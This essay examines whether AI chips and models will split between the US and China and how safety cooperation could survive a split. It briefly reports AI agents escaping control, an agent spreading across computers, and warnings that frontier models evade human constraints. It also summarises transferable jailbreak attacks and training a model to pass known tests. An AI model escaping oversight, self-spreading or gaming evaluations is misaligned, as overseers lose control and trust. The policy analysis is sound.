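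She considers this the worst of both worlds because everyone pays for two sets of chips and standards yet neither side gets the security it wanted.

García-Herrero's second step fits China, where Huawei's share of the chip market is approaching Nvidia's and the two companies' systems are incompatible. It fits other countries less well. Huawei struggles to make enough advanced chips for China and has few to export, so the hardware has not split in most of the world. Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia, for example, can't yet choose between two complete supplies of hardware. She points out that this would change if China mastered advanced lithography.

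A hardware split also affects users less than they might expect. As long as developers support both kinds of chip, as DeepSeek does with V4, the main effect of having two chip industries is that engineers duplicate work.

The third step is weaker. It shows that governments can't seal off models completely, but a partial split can still matter. Many Chinese users get past the Great Firewall, yet few people would say it has failed. A rule that kept Chinese models out of banks, hospitals, ministries and the big cloud services would divide most of the commercial market, even if hobbyists still used them at home.

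The summary's claim that distillation leaves "almost no trace" is also only partly right. It is very hard to prove from a finished model that its developer copied another one, but the company whose model is being copied can find evidence in its own records, because thousands of accounts asking similar questions leave a pattern. Anthropic says it found the 24,000 accounts this way.

Three developments could make models split too.

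**Closed frontier models.** The best American models are closed, and in June 2026 Washington cut foreigners off from two of them for nineteen days. García-Herrero argues that such a ban doesn't hold because abilities leak, but DeepSeek V4's eight-month lag suggests that they leak slowly. That delay hardly matters to a company summarising contracts, but it matters a good deal for finding software flaws, because an attacker with the newer model can break into systems that defenders with the older one think are safe.

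China could also stop the flow of open-source models out of the country. Its proposed export licensing would approve these releases almost automatically, but the government could later use the same system to approve far fewer.

**Bans on use** would be most effective if many countries adopted them together, and they could agree on one through Pax Silica. Nothing in its texts requires a ban today, and members such as Singapore and Japan have good reason to resist. A serious cyberattack traced to a Chinese open-weight model could quickly change their position.

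If DeepSeek comes to rely mainly on Huawei's Ascend chips, a future model might use a number format or a way of moving data that works well on those chips but badly on Nvidia's. AMD's quick recovery after V4's release suggests this would cause a delay rather than a lasting split, although engineers might never give a less popular model the same attention.

Of the three, closed models seem the most likely to divide users in the next few years, because governments and companies can close a model without anyone else's agreement. DeepSeek, Alibaba and a few other companies could cause this division just by no longer releasing their best weights, for commercial reasons or because Beijing asked them to. Countries that now avoid choosing a side by downloading Chinese models would then have to rent models from one side or the other.

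García-Herrero is therefore right that models are harder to divide than chips, but models are shared today largely because Chinese developers choose to release them. If they keep doing so, the partial split she describes would be better for most countries than she suggests. Those countries would still pay for some of the duplicated hardware, but their hospitals and start-ups could keep using models from both sides.

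## What would a split do to safety cooperation, and how could links be kept?

A lot of safety work crosses borders today without diplomacy. American government testers could examine GLM-5.2 because anyone can download it, and its Chinese developer could study hijacking attacks that researchers elsewhere had published. If companies and governments stopped sharing models and findings, each side would know only what the other chose to tell it.

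But a split could also make some failures less severe, because a fault in one AI stack might leave the other running.

### What could stop at the border

In November 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that a huge number of computer systems use to record their activity. Alibaba told the program's maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, and they issued a fix that anyone could install, including users in China. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud company for six months because the company had not also promptly told the ministry. Chinese rules from that year also forbid sharing unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker.

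AI developers make similar discoveries and could learn from each other's accidents, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in 2026. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, also discusses a breach involving Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and argues that companies and researchers in the United States and China need direct channels for safety information. If OpenAI and Moonshot had made the same mistake, a third laboratory could avoid it by reading their accounts, but only if it was allowed to see them.

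A fix made for one system may not work on another either. Correcting a CUDA kernel doesn't help Huawei's customers, even if the kernel they use has the same fault.

Separate tests would mainly raise costs, since a company selling in both blocs would have to pass two sets. They become dangerous when a government ignores a true warning because a rival's agency issued it. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak, which was useful to anyone running them, but Chinese officials could easily have dismissed the finding as advertising for American products.

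### Would two stacks fail together?

Suppose an AI stack has a 10% chance each year of a fault so serious that everyone must stop using it. If the whole world relies on one stack, there is a 10% chance that everyone loses AI at once. With two stacks that fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1%, but the chance that at least one fails rises to 19%.

Whether two stacks are safer than one depends on the type of harm. Two stacks protect better against an outage, because half the world can keep working and perhaps help the other half. But if a single failure could hurt people everywhere, such as a model helping someone release a dangerous virus, a second equally risky stack would nearly double the danger.

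The 1% figure is also too low if the stacks share flaws. If half of each stack's risk came from shared flaws, the chance of losing both would be about 5%.

Existing models share many flaws. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four possible answers, models that chose among the wrong ones at random would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

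Attacks can also carry over from one model to another. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used small open models to develop strings of text that make a model answer harmful requests. The strings worked up to 84% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internals the researchers could not see, but only 2.1% of the time on Anthropic's Claude 2. One possible reason is that one of the small models, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. If so, the distillation that American companies complain about could also be spreading their models' weaknesses to Chinese models.

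These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's models. But American and Chinese developers still train on much of the same public text and use many of the same methods, so a split tomorrow would not produce two independent systems. The Claude 2 result also shows that models from two companies in the same country can have quite different weaknesses, so the world can get some of the safety benefits of diversity without incompatible blocs.

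Protection from coercion is a stronger argument for a second stack. In the summer of 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models, and Fortune (2026) reported that it also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. A foreign customer of both companies had two suppliers subject to the same government. A Chinese model would have been a real alternative. But it only protects customers who are still free to use it, so a country locked into either bloc would gain little.

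### The 2026 debate about slowing down

Each side depends on the other most for slowing AI development. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors.

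In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed the letter and stressed that it was a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. That limited request probably made the letter easier to sign. The tech news site The Decoder noted that the signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, disagreed with one another.

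Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they wanted government help because, as in the race models, no company could risk slowing down alone. By September the worry was more urgent. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

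That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown and proposed three steps: companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments would work with industry to control the pace, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible American law with five elements:

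- developers would have to assess the risks of their models
- outsiders would test and audit them
- evaluators would work inside the companies
- speed limits would prevent AI from improving itself without human control, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one
- the government could control the pace at the frontier and block risky training

Amodei still opposes a full pause, partly because it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and, alongside Amodei's essay, disclosed a delay to its own training.

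The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had supported the September call, but the November proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Some lawmakers wanted more than a slowdown. In September they were already demanding liability laws and a ban on superintelligence, according to *'Hit the Brakes'* (Common Dreams, 2026).

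In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the British think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) takes Anthropic's warning seriously but objects to using it as a pretext for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry with China.

The White House has preferred voluntary promises. Six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

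### How much a slowdown depends on China

Most safety rules would barely affect the race with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the rules would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model. If American companies could otherwise train a model ten times as big as China's best, they could still train one about 9.8 times as big.

If American companies had to wait 60 to 90 days before each new generation and Chinese companies never waited, three or four waits would use up the eight-month lead that CAISI measured over DeepSeek V4. This calculation is rough, because Chinese developers learn from American models, so a slower frontier would probably slow them too, and they would still be short of chips. But it suggests that the United States could wait a few times by itself but couldn't keep doing so indefinitely.

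China has the opposite worry, because a slowdown for everyone could keep it in second place. According to Thorbecke, Beijing has dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Amodei's wish to keep the export controls makes that suspicion easier to understand. The controls give American companies more time to be careful, but because of them China has less reason to trust an American offer to slow down together.

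A limit that applied only above a certain level of capability would be easier for China to accept, because American companies would reach it first and Chinese companies could keep catching up until they reached it too. American companies would give up part of their lead in return for a promise that Beijing wouldn't have to keep until later.

### The Qiushi essay

In mid-November, an essay on global AI governance in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned in unusually blunt terms that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It said that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival.

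*Trump on superintelligence* (Jacques Thibodeau, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Thibodeau cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing down.

Before the essay appeared, Beijing had released a safety framework warning that AI might develop in a self-accelerating way. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that worry Anthropic's researchers. Chinese policymakers therefore seem to take loss of control seriously, as some Americans do.

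Chinese companies seem less worried. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". Thibodeau's impression is that Chinese companies now expect AI to match humans but think less about AI that far surpasses humans. That would help explain why a frightening essay and an ambitious research plan can appear in the same month, but American companies also warn about self-improving AI while working towards it.

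### Talks between Washington and Beijing

During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the US and China established a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they have published few details so far. Officials had discussed early warnings at meetings in New York beforehand, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

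*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official accounts, which match closely except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". A week later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more ambitious agenda, saying he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had publicly said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

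Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails".

Bessent gave one example: humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Thibodeau found little more in China's short record of the meeting.

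These talks are worth having even if they produce no treaty, because an official who knows whom to call is less likely to mistake an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. But Trump's statements have changed so often that no company could base its plans on them.

### Incident reports and minimum standards

Governments could keep links across a split by sharing incident reports, agreeing on common minimum standards, recognizing each other's tests, and having neutral countries handle certification.

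**Incident reporting** is the most advanced, because Washington and Beijing have already agreed to it in principle. They still have to decide what counts as an incident and how quickly to report it. Companies also have to report incidents to their own governments first. California and New York set deadlines for this, while China relies heavily on developers to report promptly.

The government that receives a report can check part of it. If the report describes an attack on an open-weight model, that government's engineers can download the model and try the attack, but they can't check whether the sender has withheld something worse.

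Secrecy is the main obstacle to sharing incident reports, since a useful report can reveal what a model can do and how to attack it. The two sides could start with incidents that already affect both, such as an agent spreading through computers in several countries. Both would want to stop it, and they would have little left to hide by then.

**Common minimum standards** would require the two governments to agree on a short list of things that no developer may do. The list might include helping people make biological weapons, or letting AI decide alone to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The two governments wouldn't have to settle their disagreements about political speech, much as Europe and the United States agreed on satellite navigation signals in 2004 without merging their systems.

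Outsiders could check a promise that a public model won't help with biological weapons by testing the model. A promise about AI in nuclear command would rest on trust and each side's fear of an accident, because outsiders couldn't inspect those systems.

A limit on training would fall in between. Satellites can help locate large data centres, but they can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. The political obstacle is Trump's opposition to global rules, although he might find a short agreement between two countries easier to accept.

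### Shared tests and neutral certifiers

**Mutual recognition** means each side accepts the other's test results without having to adopt the same laws. Regulators would have to agree to it, and testing bodies such as CAISI and its Chinese counterparts would have to trust each other's work.

Drug regulation provides a precedent. Since 2019 the United States has been able to rely on drug factory inspections by every EU country's regulators, but only after years of assessing their work. This arrangement was between allies, and the factories weren't military secrets.

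Open-weight models are the easiest place to begin. A testing body can publish a digital fingerprint of the file it tested, and a bank can check that its own copy has the same fingerprint. If anyone has changed the file, even to remove a single refusal, the fingerprint won't match. The bank would still have to trust that the tests were good. Customers can't make this check with a closed model, because only the developer has the file.

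The most important tests are the hardest to share. A detailed test for help with biological weapons contains dangerous information, and a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass the test. American and Chinese testers could more easily begin with tests for hijacking and data leaks, because companies in both countries want protection from them. Even then, as with agent protocols, each side would have to trust the other's certificates.

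Neutral certifiers might help where rivals don't trust each other. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) suggests that technically capable middle powers such as Singapore, South Korea and India could take on this role. Nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, so Tran argues that trust has to come from institutions that test and audit. Drug regulators similarly can approve a medicine based on clinical trials without knowing exactly how it works.

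Both powers would have to accept the certifier, and developers would have to give it access. It could then confirm that a company ran the tests it claims, and repeat some of them, without sharing the model with the other side. This would be especially useful for closed models.

Finding a country that both sides consider neutral is hard. All three of Tran's candidates belong to Pax Silica, the American-led group, and Singapore now needs American licences for advanced chips. Beijing could reasonably doubt that a Singaporean certifier would defy Washington. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, but it would need years to build the expertise. A joint team from several countries might be more credible than a team from any one of them.

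Middle powers also benefit from the rivalry. Tran describes them delaying commitments and staying ambiguous to keep access to both sides. This is sensible for them, but it makes their position awkward if they are also meant to act as referees.

### The case for leaving rules different

Some people think governments should stop trying to bring AI rules together. *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that differing rules are a reality to work with rather than a failure. On this view, the institutions that use AI, such as banks deciding on loans, drug laboratories and city governments, will make the important decisions about adopting it.

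That argument works well for many uses of AI. France and Indonesia can have different rules on automated loans without making each other's borrowers less safe, and each can learn from the other's mistakes. Banks and drug companies already follow different rules in each country where they operate. A single global rule could also be bad, and would be much harder to correct than a national one.

Different rules still make compliance harder. Faveri and colleagues find that companies are often unsure which standards to follow and even whom to hire to check their compliance. Large companies can pay lawyers to sort this out, but a small exporter may stay out of the market.

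The argument is much weaker for harms that cross borders. A French bank can't protect itself from a hacking agent that runs on a server abroad by following French rules. The CFR article is about adoption, so it doesn't really claim otherwise. Governments could let most rules differ and cooperate only on the few dangers that no country can keep out by itself. That would require much less of Washington and Beijing than a global AI treaty, and they have already agreed to start with incident reports.
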